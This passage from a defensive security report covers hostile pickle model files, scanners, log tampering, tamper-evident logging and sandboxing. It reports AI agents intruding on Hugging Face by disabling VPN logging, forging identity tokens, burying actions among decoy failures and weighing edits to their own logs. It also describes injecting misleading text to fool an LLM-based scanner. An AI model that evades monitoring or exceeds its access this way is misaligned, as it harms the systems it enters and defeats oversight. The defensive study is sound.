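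### How well scanners find hostile pickles

Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan, which flags files mostly by the names of the Python functions they import. This causes many false alarms, because legitimate models also need functions that attackers can misuse. For instance, loading YOLO, a widely used family of image-recognition models, requires `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name.

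In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. About 9% of them contained pickle files. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of those files "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

Their own scanner, also called DITTO and published in October 2026, considers how a file uses each function:

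1. It opens the file with the same loading software a user would choose, but intercepts the pickle instructions before they run.
2. It carries out the routine instructions. In place of each risky import, call or change, it puts a marker that records what would have happened.
3. It discards the steps that have no connection to a risky one. On average this reduces the record from 2,995 steps to 404.
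4. It gives the rest to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

The researchers compared DITTO with three older scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The malicious files came from earlier studies and from attacks the researchers built themselves.

| Scanner | Files it could read | False alarms | Missed attacks | Seconds per file |
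|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. ModelScan's rate is 8.4% because it marked 7 of 83 malicious files as safe. It could not read another nine, so it failed to flag 16 of the 92, or about 17%. PickleScan's perfect score likewise omits at least seven malicious files. An organisation can avoid most of this problem by rejecting any file that its scanner fails to read.

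False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because nearly 9% of the test files were malicious and the share on a hub is far smaller. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 models are malicious. DITTO would flag those 10 and about 70 harmless ones, so one alarm in eight would be real. With PickleScan, which would flag about 2,870 harmless ones, roughly one alarm in 290 would be real, and few people would keep investigating at that rate.

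DITTO's result is a large improvement, but the scanner may still miss some attacks. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of all attacks, a scanner that misses about 3% of attacks could have found all of them. They weren't a random sample, and researchers keep finding new gaps in scanners.

The result also depends on the language model that makes the final judgement. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstration files that ran a harmless command, but it made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker might also plant text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, hiding a payload and a false reassurance among more than 800 harmless steps. DITTO still found the payload, though a determined attacker would try more than once.

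### What a clean scan shows

A clean scan shows that the scanner recognised nothing malicious in the parts it read of one version of a file. Scanning is still useful because it catches crude attacks, including many of the malicious pickles that researchers have found on Hugging Face. But DITTO reads only pickle data, so it could not have found the Mir2k trojan or the payload in the fake model from 24 November, which had no weights.

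A file can also be too large for a scanner to check. Hugging Face says in *Malware Scanning* that it runs every file through ClamAV, an antivirus program, each time a repository changes. However, KIberblick reports a limit of 2 GB, citing Hugging Face's documentation, and *ClamAV*, a user's post on the company's forum, gives the same limit for the program itself. If that is right, most language models are too big to scan. A model with 9 billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, takes up 4.5 GB even at half a byte per parameter. Hugging Face adds that a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan or may have caused an error, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed.

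A scan also doesn't cover what the publisher uploads later. A team can deal with this by recording the file's hash, a short value calculated from its contents, and using only files that match. KIberblick cautions that a matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is harmless. A team that had kept using Mir2k's first version would have avoided the hostile template but still had the trojan. Hashes also help find known malicious files under other names. KIberblick used one to identify a copy of a "timdedid" model that was still available from Ollama on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

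Running the model on a test machine catches some of what scanning misses, because it exposes encoded and fetched code as soon as either acts. A model that starts a shell while loading has given reason enough to reject it. An uneventful run is much weaker evidence, because the test may not have met the conditions that trigger the payload. Careful testers use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can discard afterwards, but Faisal reports that the Mir2k trojan checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continues. The "timdedid" templates activated only when the user's latest message contained the words "What is". A tester could easily have typed them, but the attack also needed an agent that could run commands.

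How much a quiet test run reveals depends on how likely a hostile model is to expose itself during the test. Let *h* be the probability, before the test, that a model is hostile, and *d* the probability that a hostile model would expose itself. After a quiet run, the probability that the model is hostile is *h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*). If *h* is 1% and *d* is 90%, a quiet run lowers the probability to 0.1%. If *d* is only 10%, the probability falls to 0.9%, and the tester has learned almost nothing. For an unfamiliar model, the tester doesn't know *d*, because the attacker chose the conditions under which the model exposes itself.

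Testers can raise *d* by making the test machine resemble the real one, with the same time zone, the same tools and fake credentials in the usual places. They can't reproduce conditions they haven't thought of, but a payload written for the real machine will run when its conditions are met there, so monitoring the model on that machine while it works is also worthwhile.

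## Tampering with logs and forensic evidence

Monitoring a running model produces telemetry, records of program activity that defenders use to detect and investigate attacks. If a payload interferes with those records, the owner may not learn which credentials to replace or which machines to rebuild.

In April 2026, MITRE changed how its catalogue of attack techniques classifies such interference, splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth covers attackers who hide among legitimate activity, while Defense Impairment covers those who disable, degrade or compromise security controls.

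### Five kinds of interference

| What the attacker does | What investigators lose | What trace remains | Outside record that still shows the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blends in with normal activity | The contrast that would have drawn attention | The complete record, under an innocent-looking name | Network records of an unusual destination |
| Stops a record from being made | Events from then on | A gap, or a sensor that goes quiet | Logs of the services the payload contacted |
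| Deletes records | Past events | A missing stretch, and sometimes a record of the deletion | Copies already sent to a log server |
| Alters records | The true version of past events | Contradictions with other records | The earlier copy, for comparison |
| Floods the log with noise | Time, and any entries an overloaded logger drops | A burst of activity with the important entries buried in it | Cloud and cluster logs of which credentials were used |

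MITRE classifies blending in as Stealth. Deleting logs counts as impairment, since the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1685.006 Clear Linux or Mac System Logs* lists it under the technique of disabling or modifying tools. Stopping logging and altering records also fit under impairment. Flooding the logs could fit either category, depending on whether the attacker wants to hide among the extra entries or overload the logger.

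An attacker who makes malicious activity look normal leaves the records intact and relies on nobody reading them closely. This disguises what a payload does, not just its code, as encoding would. LiteLLM's March backdoor, for example, was disguised as a telemetry service.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face included a case of the second kind. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that when OpenAI's agents joined the company's VPN, they set the VPN program to save nothing to disk and send no logs to its maker, Tailscale. An investigator who examined only that machine's disk would have found little. But a machine must register to join such a network, and Tailscale later confirmed that a stolen key had been used.

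Attackers often delete logs in ordinary attacks. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that analysts saw evidence of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated, and notes that some popular malware deletes logs automatically. Altered logs can be more harmful than missing ones, because investigators who find a gap at least know that something happened, while a plausible false entry may send them to the wrong machine.

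Flooding a logging system with activity can make it lose records, as well as making the remaining ones harder to find. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports stress tests in which existing logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries because they couldn't keep up. A payload that generates enough activity could therefore cause losses without tampering with the log directly, though the sudden load is likely to attract attention.

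### Which records an intruder can change

Whether investigators can rely on a record depends mostly on who could have changed it. The argument has four premises:

1. A payload has the authority of the program that loaded it.
2. That authority covers the program's own memory and every file its account may write to.
3. The payload can therefore change any record kept in those places, and can influence what the program records from then on.
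4. It cannot change a copy that has already gone to a system where it has no right to change anything.

Records made under that authority after the compromise may therefore be false, and older records still stored under it may have been altered. Copies sent outside its control before the compromise are unaffected. With load-time execution, the compromise begins when the payload starts. Investigators seldom know exactly when that was, so they should assume the earliest time that fits the evidence.

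Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the log server works. If the loading program's credentials also let it delete files there, the copies are no safer than the originals. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, assume a server that lets each machine add records but never change or remove existing ones.

OpenAI's agents reasoned similarly during the July test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that several realised they could edit the logs in their own containers but correctly concluded that those logs were not the real record.

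#### Python audit hooks

Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which were proposed in PEP 578. A hook is a function that Python calls when a program is about to do something sensitive, such as importing a module or opening a file or network connection. The hook can record the event or stop it. Python also calls the hooks when it looks up a function by name while loading a pickle file, which makes them useful for monitoring models stored in that format.

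The hook runs in the same process as the payload, so once the payload is running, neither the hook nor anything it keeps in memory is reliable evidence. But Python calls the hook before it looks up the payload's first function. If the hook reports that lookup to another machine and waits for confirmation before letting Python continue, the record of how the attack began is safe, even if later records are unreliable.

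#### Host sensors

A host sensor records activity from inside the operating system, such as a program starting or opening a file. The records pass through the kernel's memory to a program that runs as root. A payload running under an ordinary account can't write to the kernel's memory or to that program, so the sensor's records stay reliable as long as the payload lacks administrator rights. A payload confined to a container also can't reach a sensor on the host.

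Privilege escalation removes that protection. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls all log entries generated after the attacker controls the operating system "worthless". If the payload ran as root from the start, as on the researcher's GPU server described earlier, the host's own records are doubtful from the moment the model loads.

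Sensors also miss a lot when nobody interferes with them. Gandhi and colleagues compared 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel with seven sets of logging rules, most of them from official security standards. The best set would have recorded an average of 15.4% of the requests an attack made to the operating system. Five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks. A credential stealer makes different requests from a kernel exploit, so these percentages don't carry over to model payloads, but they show that an empty log is weak evidence that no attack took place. Recording everything with Linux's standard audit system added up to 261% overhead to one of the programs they tested.

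#### Cluster audit logs

Kubernetes can record every request to a cluster's control interface. The interface makes this record itself, on machines that ordinary pods cannot write to. A payload that reads a secret or creates a privileged pod therefore leaves an entry that it can't remove from inside its pod. An intruder with administrator rights over the whole cluster may also be able to change the settings that govern future logging.

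An entry in this log shows which credential was used for a request, but not who or what used it. Elastic points out that a payload's commands may appear as the activity of a legitimate service account. In the July intrusion, according to noze, the agents also found a signing key and used it to issue valid identity tokens. Investigators could misidentify who used such a token even if the log recorded it correctly. Elastic therefore recommends combining records of programs collecting credentials on a host with cluster and cloud records of those credentials being used, especially from an unfamiliar address.

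#### Network records

A firewall, router or proxy outside the machine can record each connection's destination, time and size. Even a payload with root access to the machine can't alter those records unless it also breaks into the device that keeps them. Hatagale reports that the July agents often avoided the logging built into software libraries when they sent out results. That traffic still had to cross the network, where an outside device could record it.

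Network records usually don't reveal what encrypted traffic contained, though investigators can answer some questions from its volume alone. noze reports that the agents read an internal database at Hugging Face, and that the company's network records ruled out bulk copying of data but not the theft of a few tokens.

### Are sensors inside the machine still worth having?

A sensor that a payload could tamper with can still be useful, because an attacker has to know it is there, obtain the necessary authority and act before the sensor sends the evidence elsewhere. Many attackers don't manage all three, and some don't try. Elastic lists the traces that OpenAI's agents left at Hugging Face: repeats of commands that had already succeeded, malformed commands straight after skilled ones, and encryption keys.

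Tampering also carries a risk for the attacker. Mishra and Sekar argue that if a system reliably detects changes to its logs, an attacker may prefer to leave them alone. A suspicious entry among millions might go unnoticed, but altering the logs would certainly raise an alarm.

An alarm from a sensor inside the machine is good evidence of an attack, because an intruder rarely has a reason to fake one, except as a distraction. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing happened, so investigators need records that the payload could not have reached to rule out an attack.

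### How quickly the copies leave

MITRE's *Indicator Removal* advises defenders to forward events to a log server automatically and with as little delay as possible. Most logging systems collect entries and send them in batches, because sending each one separately is slow. If a machine records 200 events a second and sends them every 5 seconds, 1,000 entries exist only on that machine just before a batch leaves. An intruder who gains control at that moment can delete all of them, including those that would have shown how the intruder got in.

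An attack can finish in much less than five seconds. Mishra and Sekar tested the published exploits for three recent Linux flaws that let an ordinary user become administrator, and all of them finished within 15 milliseconds.

Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog to shorten the delay. It stores logs on a small separate computer attached to the machine by USB, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the machine erase old ones. HardLog treats two kinds of event differently:

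- Before a program starts or changes its permissions, the machine waits until the device has stored every entry so far. These events are rare, and attackers usually need one of them to take control.
- For frequent events, such as reading a file, the machine carries on and the entry reaches the device within 15 milliseconds.

At 200 events a second, a delay of 15 milliseconds leaves about three entries exposed instead of 1,000. HardLog slowed the researchers' test programs by an average of 6.3%. The main drawback is that every machine needs the extra device and a modified operating system, and a cloud customer usually can't install either.

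Gandhi and colleagues, who included all three of HardLog's authors, later judged 15 milliseconds too slow. On their machine, even a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to load and overwrite a chosen piece of memory. Their design, OmniLog, puts each entry in protected memory before allowing the event to happen, and slowed programs by less than 4% on average. HardLog's delay matters more for a payload that stays inside the process that loaded it than for one that begins by starting a shell, as many do, because HardLog stores the log before any new program runs.

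Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, needs no special hardware. It sends log entries to a remote server after a typical delay of 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with a total slowdown of 9.5% in demanding tests. But it depends on the network, so even an interruption of less than a second lets entries pile up on the machine.

### Tamper-evident logs

A laptop that is offline for hours has to keep its logs on disk until it reconnects. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to detect changes to such a log. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. Later systems build on the same idea.

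The method uses two standard tools. A hash function, H, turns any input into a short value from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. HMAC combines a secret key with some data to produce a tag, and only someone who has the key can produce the right tag for that data. Before logging begins, the machine and a trusted auditor elsewhere share a first key, K(1). For each entry, numbered *i*, the machine does the following:

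1. It calculates a tag from the current key, the new entry and the previous tag: T(*i*) = HMAC(K(*i*), entry(*i*), T(*i*−1)). For the first entry, the previous tag is an agreed starting value.
2. It calculates the next key: K(*i*+1) = H(K(*i*)).
3. It erases the old key, K(*i*).

The auditor, who still has K(1), can calculate every later key and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey's original scheme links the entries through a separate hash chain instead of the previous tag, with the same effect.

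Suppose an intruder takes control just after the machine has finished with entry 3. The disk holds three entries and their tags, and the memory holds K(4). To change entry 2 without detection, the intruder needs a new T(2), which requires K(2). The machine has erased that key, and recovering it from K(4) would mean reversing the hash function twice. Removing entry 2 would also be detected, because entry 3 would then be in second place with a tag that doesn't match. If the intruder arrives a moment earlier, before the machine erases K(3), entry 3 is unprotected as well.

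The intruder can, however, forge entries from number 4 onwards. The intruder has K(4) and can calculate every later key, so even a completely false entry will carry a valid tag. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can prevent this, because from then on the intruder controls what the machine writes.

#### Cutting off the end

The intruder can also delete entry 3 and change nothing else. Entries 1 and 2 still have correct tags, so the shortened log passes the check and looks as if the machine wrote only two entries. The auditor needs another way to know how long the log should be.

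Schneier and Kelsey's solution is a closing record, a final entry that the machine writes when it finishes a log normally. The machine then erases the last key, so nobody can later add a valid closing record at an earlier point. A log without a closing record is suspicious, but a machine that crashes doesn't write one either. Ahmad and colleagues count false alarms after harmless crashes among the main weaknesses of tamper-evident logs. The machine can also report the number of entries to an outside server at intervals, which protects everything up to the last report.

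Some later designs keep the newest tag as proof of where the log ends. Zhao and colleagues explain that this fails if the older tags are stored in readable form, since an intruder can delete the recent entries and present an older tag as the newest. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it stores.

In the basic scheme, each tag depends on the one before, so if an overloaded machine drops a single entry, the auditor can't verify any of the entries after it. WinSeal avoids this by giving each entry a number and a key that depends on that number, so the auditor can still check the remaining entries.

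None of this restores a deleted entry. As Mishra and Sekar point out, an owner who knows only that somebody tampered with the log has to assume the worst about everything on the machine. Schneier and Kelsey add that only storage that cannot be overwritten prevents deletion. They give the example of the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also say that their method is unnecessary where a machine has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, since it can send each entry there. Most servers that load models have such a connection, so prompt forwarding is the better choice for them. A server with no other outgoing access will need a firewall exception for the log server.

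### How Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to sort through security telemetry and connect related signals. Records of the attack existed, but getting someone to act on them took longer than it should have. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alert's priority was never raised. Hatagale adds that the system did not page the on-call staff.

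The investigators worked mainly from the agents' own logs, which were on the container at Modal that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security, said it retrieved the logs while stopping the intrusion. It then matched them with records from its dataset workers and its public interface.

The agents' logs are poor evidence on their own, because the agents had root access to the container and could have changed anything in it. The dataset workers' records have a similar weakness, since agents took over some of those machines. The reconstruction is convincing mainly where these logs agree with records the agents could not reach, such as network traffic logs. It is least reliable for actions that left no such record, and the total of about 17,600 includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

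The agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent, which also made the logs hard to read. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hatagale explains that the agents had left their encryption key in their own logs, and that the investigators used it to decode the rest.

#### Decoys and dead ends

Hugging Face had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated "genuine impact from decoy activity". The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

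Much of the "decoy" activity probably came from failed and repeated attempts rather than a deliberate effort to flood the log, though investigators have to sort through it either way. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the company's later explanation that most actions went nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that sent data out, about 0.3% of the total. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes one exploit that the agents ran against six copies of the same pod within six minutes, with identical results.

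noze also lists "cleanup" among the agents' activities on the last day, without specifying what they removed.

#### Why hosted AI models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried leading AI models hosted by other companies, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending them many real attack commands and payloads, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

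Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, which is fair, because the same requests should fail when they come from a real attacker. A small company may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it could arrange access in advance with a provider or a forensic firm.

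AI analysis can miss evidence of tampering. In their separate investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They had a model search about 1,300 transcripts for signs of tampering and later found several cases it had missed.

Outside evidence supports part of the reconstruction. HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them. The uploads cover eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, when the agents were gaining most of their privileges. HiddenLayer collected the files without help from Hugging Face or OpenAI, so they are a useful check on both companies' accounts. HiddenLayer says its analysis can't independently prove where the files came from, and many are still encrypted.

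## How sandboxing limits the damage

The most useful description of a sandbox lists the access it denies. An administrator learns much more from hearing that a model server has no network connection and can read only one folder than from hearing that it is "sandboxed".

Sandboxing can apply restrictions at several layers. The software that loads the model can refuse to carry out some of the file's instructions. The operating system, a virtual machine or a separate computer can then restrict any code that does run. Because different software or hardware enforces each layer, a flaw in one often leaves the others intact.

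### Loaders that refuse most functions

Ordinary pickle loading lets a file name any Python function. With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch reads the file with its own pickle interpreter. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this interpreter permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain tensors and some basic types, and it can't import anything during loading. If a file names any other function, loading stops with an error.

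`torch.load` has used `weights_only=True` by default since PyTorch 2.6. To explain the change, PyTorch's *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies* cites a ByteDance intern who attacked large training runs partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the files where a run saves its progress.

The main drawback of `weights_only` is incompatibility with some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that `weights_only` would refuse. Those 219 were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to. An administrator can force the protection back on by setting the environment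 variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. This is safe but inconvenient, because the affected models then fail to load.

#### Flaws in weights_only

A list of permitted functions doesn't help if an attacker can run code without naming a forbidden one. Researchers have found two main ways to do this.

One flaw involves TorchScript, PyTorch's format for compiled models, which a separate engine runs. DEF CON's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), a conference talk listing, describes the engine as a hidden danger behind `weights_only=True`, a setting that PyTorch's documentation called safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms that a model could run commands despite this setting in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery. PyTorch fixed the flaw in 2.6.0, the same release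 that made the setting the default, so the flaw mostly exposed careful users of older versions who had turned the setting on themselves.

The other way is to corrupt the loader's memory. *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a PyTorch flaw that could do this and might let an attacker run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) attributes the flaw to poor checks on the checkpoint file's instructions and on its description of the stored data. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

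Cherny (2026) explains in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* how a false description can cause this kind of damage. Suppose a file is described as holding a million 4-byte numbers but contains only four. If the loader relies on that description, it treats the 16 bytes of real data and almost 4 MB of neighbouring memory as one tensor. Code that later uses the tensor can then read or overwrite whatever is in that memory. PyTorch closed Cherny's report in January 2026 as out of scope. The problem resembles the one fixed in 2.10.0, but Cherny does not connect them, so upgrading may not fix both.

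An attacker can also combine the two ways. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference in which researchers used a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw while `weights_only` was on. They demonstrated the attack against a running copy of OpenSearch, a search system.

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, published with version 2.6.0, called the setting "secure to our knowledge". Since October 2025, PyTorch's documentation has warned that memory corruption may still be possible. The setting is still well worth using, since exploiting a memory flaw is usually much harder than using an ordinary pickle payload. An exploit for a memory flaw often has to match the victim's exact software.

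### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

PyTorch's fixed list works well for plain PyTorch models, but it blocks many models from libraries that define their own classes. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to create a separate list, or policy, for that library before it reads the untrusted model.

The researchers give the example of a library with a class called `Model`, which has one attribute, a `Tensor` that holds the weights. To restore a `Tensor`, the library calls a function that reads numbers from a file. PickleBall derives the policy as follows:

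1. It starts with `Model` and adds it to the list of things a pickle file may import.
2. It looks up the types of `Model`'s attributes, finds `Tensor`, and puts it in a queue for analysis.
3. It finds that `Tensor` has its own function for rebuilding itself. It adds that function to the import list and also to a shorter list of functions the file may call.
4. It adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue and continues until the queue is empty.

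`Model` doesn't require any function that starts other programs, so the policy leaves such functions out and a payload can't call them. Keeping separate lists for imports and calls matters because the import lists are long. Across the 16 libraries in the study, the policies permitted 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

PickleBall analyzes source code to list what a model file may import, but this misses some harmless items because Python programs can attach new attributes to an object while they run. When a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. This let it load 12 flair models containing unlisted training records that were no longer needed.

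The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanner studies had found 82 of the malicious models, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. A benign model counted as loaded only if it gave the same result on a test input as it did without PickleBall. The researchers compared PickleBall with `weights_only`, ModelScan and ModelTracer, which monitors what a model does as it loads.

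| Tool | Benign models accepted, of 252 | Malicious models stopped, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |
| `weights_only` | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |

All 95 benign models that `weights_only` refused came from flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of them, but it also refused two speech models that `weights_only` accepted. It did worst on YOLO, loading 19 of 63 models, mainly because the files refer to the library's classes by inconsistent names. An organisation that depends on YOLO would still need another way to load most of its models.

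PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds, and never more than 30, to create a policy, which it needs to do only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy slowed loading by 2.62% on average, with a median of 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds. However, the researchers compared PickleBall with Python's slower implementation of pickle, not the optimised one written in C, so the slowdown could be larger for someone who now uses the faster version.

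PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but most of them predate it, and they rely on obviously dangerous functions that no policy permitted. The result is weaker evidence that PickleBall would stop an attacker who knew the policy and tried to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible. They had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their tool could analyse it properly.

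### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a payload would have to exploit a flaw in the program that reads the file, such as a memory error. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has undergone independent security audits and is generally considered secure.

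The drawback is that the file alone isn't enough to rebuild a model, because the user also needs code that describes how the model's layers fit together. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the user gets that code from an untrusted source, the risk just moves from the file to the code.

A model format without executable code can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in the machine-learning library Keras and in Skops, a tool for sharing models made with the library scikit-learn. Both can describe a complete model in JSON, a plain-text data format. In Keras, an attacker could name an ordinary Python function where the loader expected a layer of the model, and the loader would call it. Keras's developers responded by limiting which modules a file could name, but the researchers then found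 a function inside Keras that could turn the protection off.

The researchers also found that Keras ignored its `safe_mode` setting when it loaded files in the older HDF5 format, without warning the user. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told them not to rely on `safe_mode` for that level of protection. The Keras developers still fixed it in version 3.11.3.

Although JSON is only text, these loaders used names in it to select which functions to call. A safetensors header also contains names, but they only label tensors, and the reader never uses them to select functions.

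The name of a setting seems to affect how safe people feel. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners a short Keras program with `safe_mode` off, and 44 worried that it could run hostile code. With `safe_mode` on, only eight did. The sample was small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the gap is large.

### Operating-system limits and containers

The restrictions described so far are meant to prevent a payload from running, and the outer layers limit what it can do if it runs anyway.

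A program has to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, but not to do arithmetic in its own memory. These requests are called system calls. Linux lets a program permanently give up the right to make certain system calls, and the same restriction applies to any program it starts. A loader can import its libraries and give up the system calls it no longer needs before opening the untrusted file. A payload that tries to start a shell then gets an error. Running the loader under a separate account also keeps it away from the user's private files.

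Limiting which system calls the program can make barely slows it, but somebody has to work out which calls the loader needs and check again when a library changes. A kernel flaw or a rule that permits too much can defeat these limits.

A container combines several such limits, and the administrator can also cap its memory use. Containers run at nearly full speed, which is partly why they are so common for model servers. But the code inside still sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel, which is large and has a long history of flaws.

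An ordinary container also does little to prevent data theft. By default it can usually connect to the internet, and it holds whatever credentials the administrator gave it.

### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, developed by Google, is a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel. It acts as a kernel for the container, handles most system calls itself, and makes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel. To reach the host, a payload would typically need one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses.

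How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls, because gVisor does not intercept ordinary arithmetic. If it added 10 microseconds to each call (an illustrative figure), reading a 14 GB model in 1 MB pieces would take 14,000 calls and add 0.14 seconds. A program that normally makes 100,000 small calls a second would take twice as long. gVisor therefore slows weight loading relatively little, but it will slow Python's startup more, because Python opens thousands of small files as it starts.

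A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's. A payload that becomes root inside the virtual machine controls a kernel that no other program uses. To escape, it needs a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

Many hypervisors emulate a long list of devices, and each one may contain flaws. Firecracker, developed by Amazon, emulates very few. It can start a virtual machine in a fraction of a second, with only a few extra megabytes of memory. Kata Containers puts each pod in a small virtual machine that a Kubernetes cluster can manage like any other pod. With either tool, each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. Many rented cloud servers are themselves virtual machines, and running another inside one can be slow or impossible.

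### Why graphics processors weaken isolation

A program uses a graphics processor, or GPU, through a driver, a large piece of software that runs partly in the kernel with full privileges. The driver has to accept complicated requests from ordinary programs. If a container can use the GPU, its code can send such requests to the host's driver, and a flaw there may give a payload control of the host. gVisor can check which kinds of request a program makes, but it still has to pass the permitted ones to the same driver. The software that connects containers to the driver can also be a weak point, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw was in that software.

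If the host gives a virtual machine a whole GPU, the driver runs inside the virtual machine and isn't shared. A payload that exploits the driver then gains control of only the virtual machine's kernel. The host relies on separate hardware to restrict which parts of memory the GPU can access. Heavy calculations run at close to normal speed because the program uses the real GPU.

The main drawback of assigning a GPU directly to a virtual machine is reduced flexibility. Other virtual machines can't use that GPU at the same time unless its hardware can be partitioned, and the host normally has to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance. The GPU also needs a thorough reset before the next customer uses it, in case data or altered firmware remains. Kata Containers supports this arrangement, but Amazon designed Firecracker without it.

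Administrators can often avoid the problem, because reading a model file doesn't require a GPU. They can open the untrusted file in a virtual machine without a GPU and send only the resulting numbers to the GPU machines.

### A separate machine without credentials

A payload on a separate computer has no shared kernel or hypervisor to attack. It may take over the whole machine, but if nobody has stored credentials or private data there, the attacker gains little more than computing power. Cherny likewise advises never loading untrusted models on systems that hold production credentials.

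The sandbox machine costs money, and staff have to move files to and from it. Its protection usually fails when somebody takes a shortcut, such as logging in to a company account from it to fetch a file. It also needs its own rules for outbound traffic, since a payload with unrestricted network access could use the machine to attack other systems.

### Converting an untrusted pickle model

Suppose a team wants to use a model with 7 billion parameters that its publisher offers only as a pickle file. At 2 bytes per parameter, it takes up 14 GB. The team can convert it like this:

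1. A machine with internet access downloads a fixed revision of the model without loading it, and copies it to a virtual disk.
2. The team creates a new virtual machine with no network connection, GPU, shared folders or credentials. It attaches the model's disk as read-only and adds an empty output disk of 15 GB.
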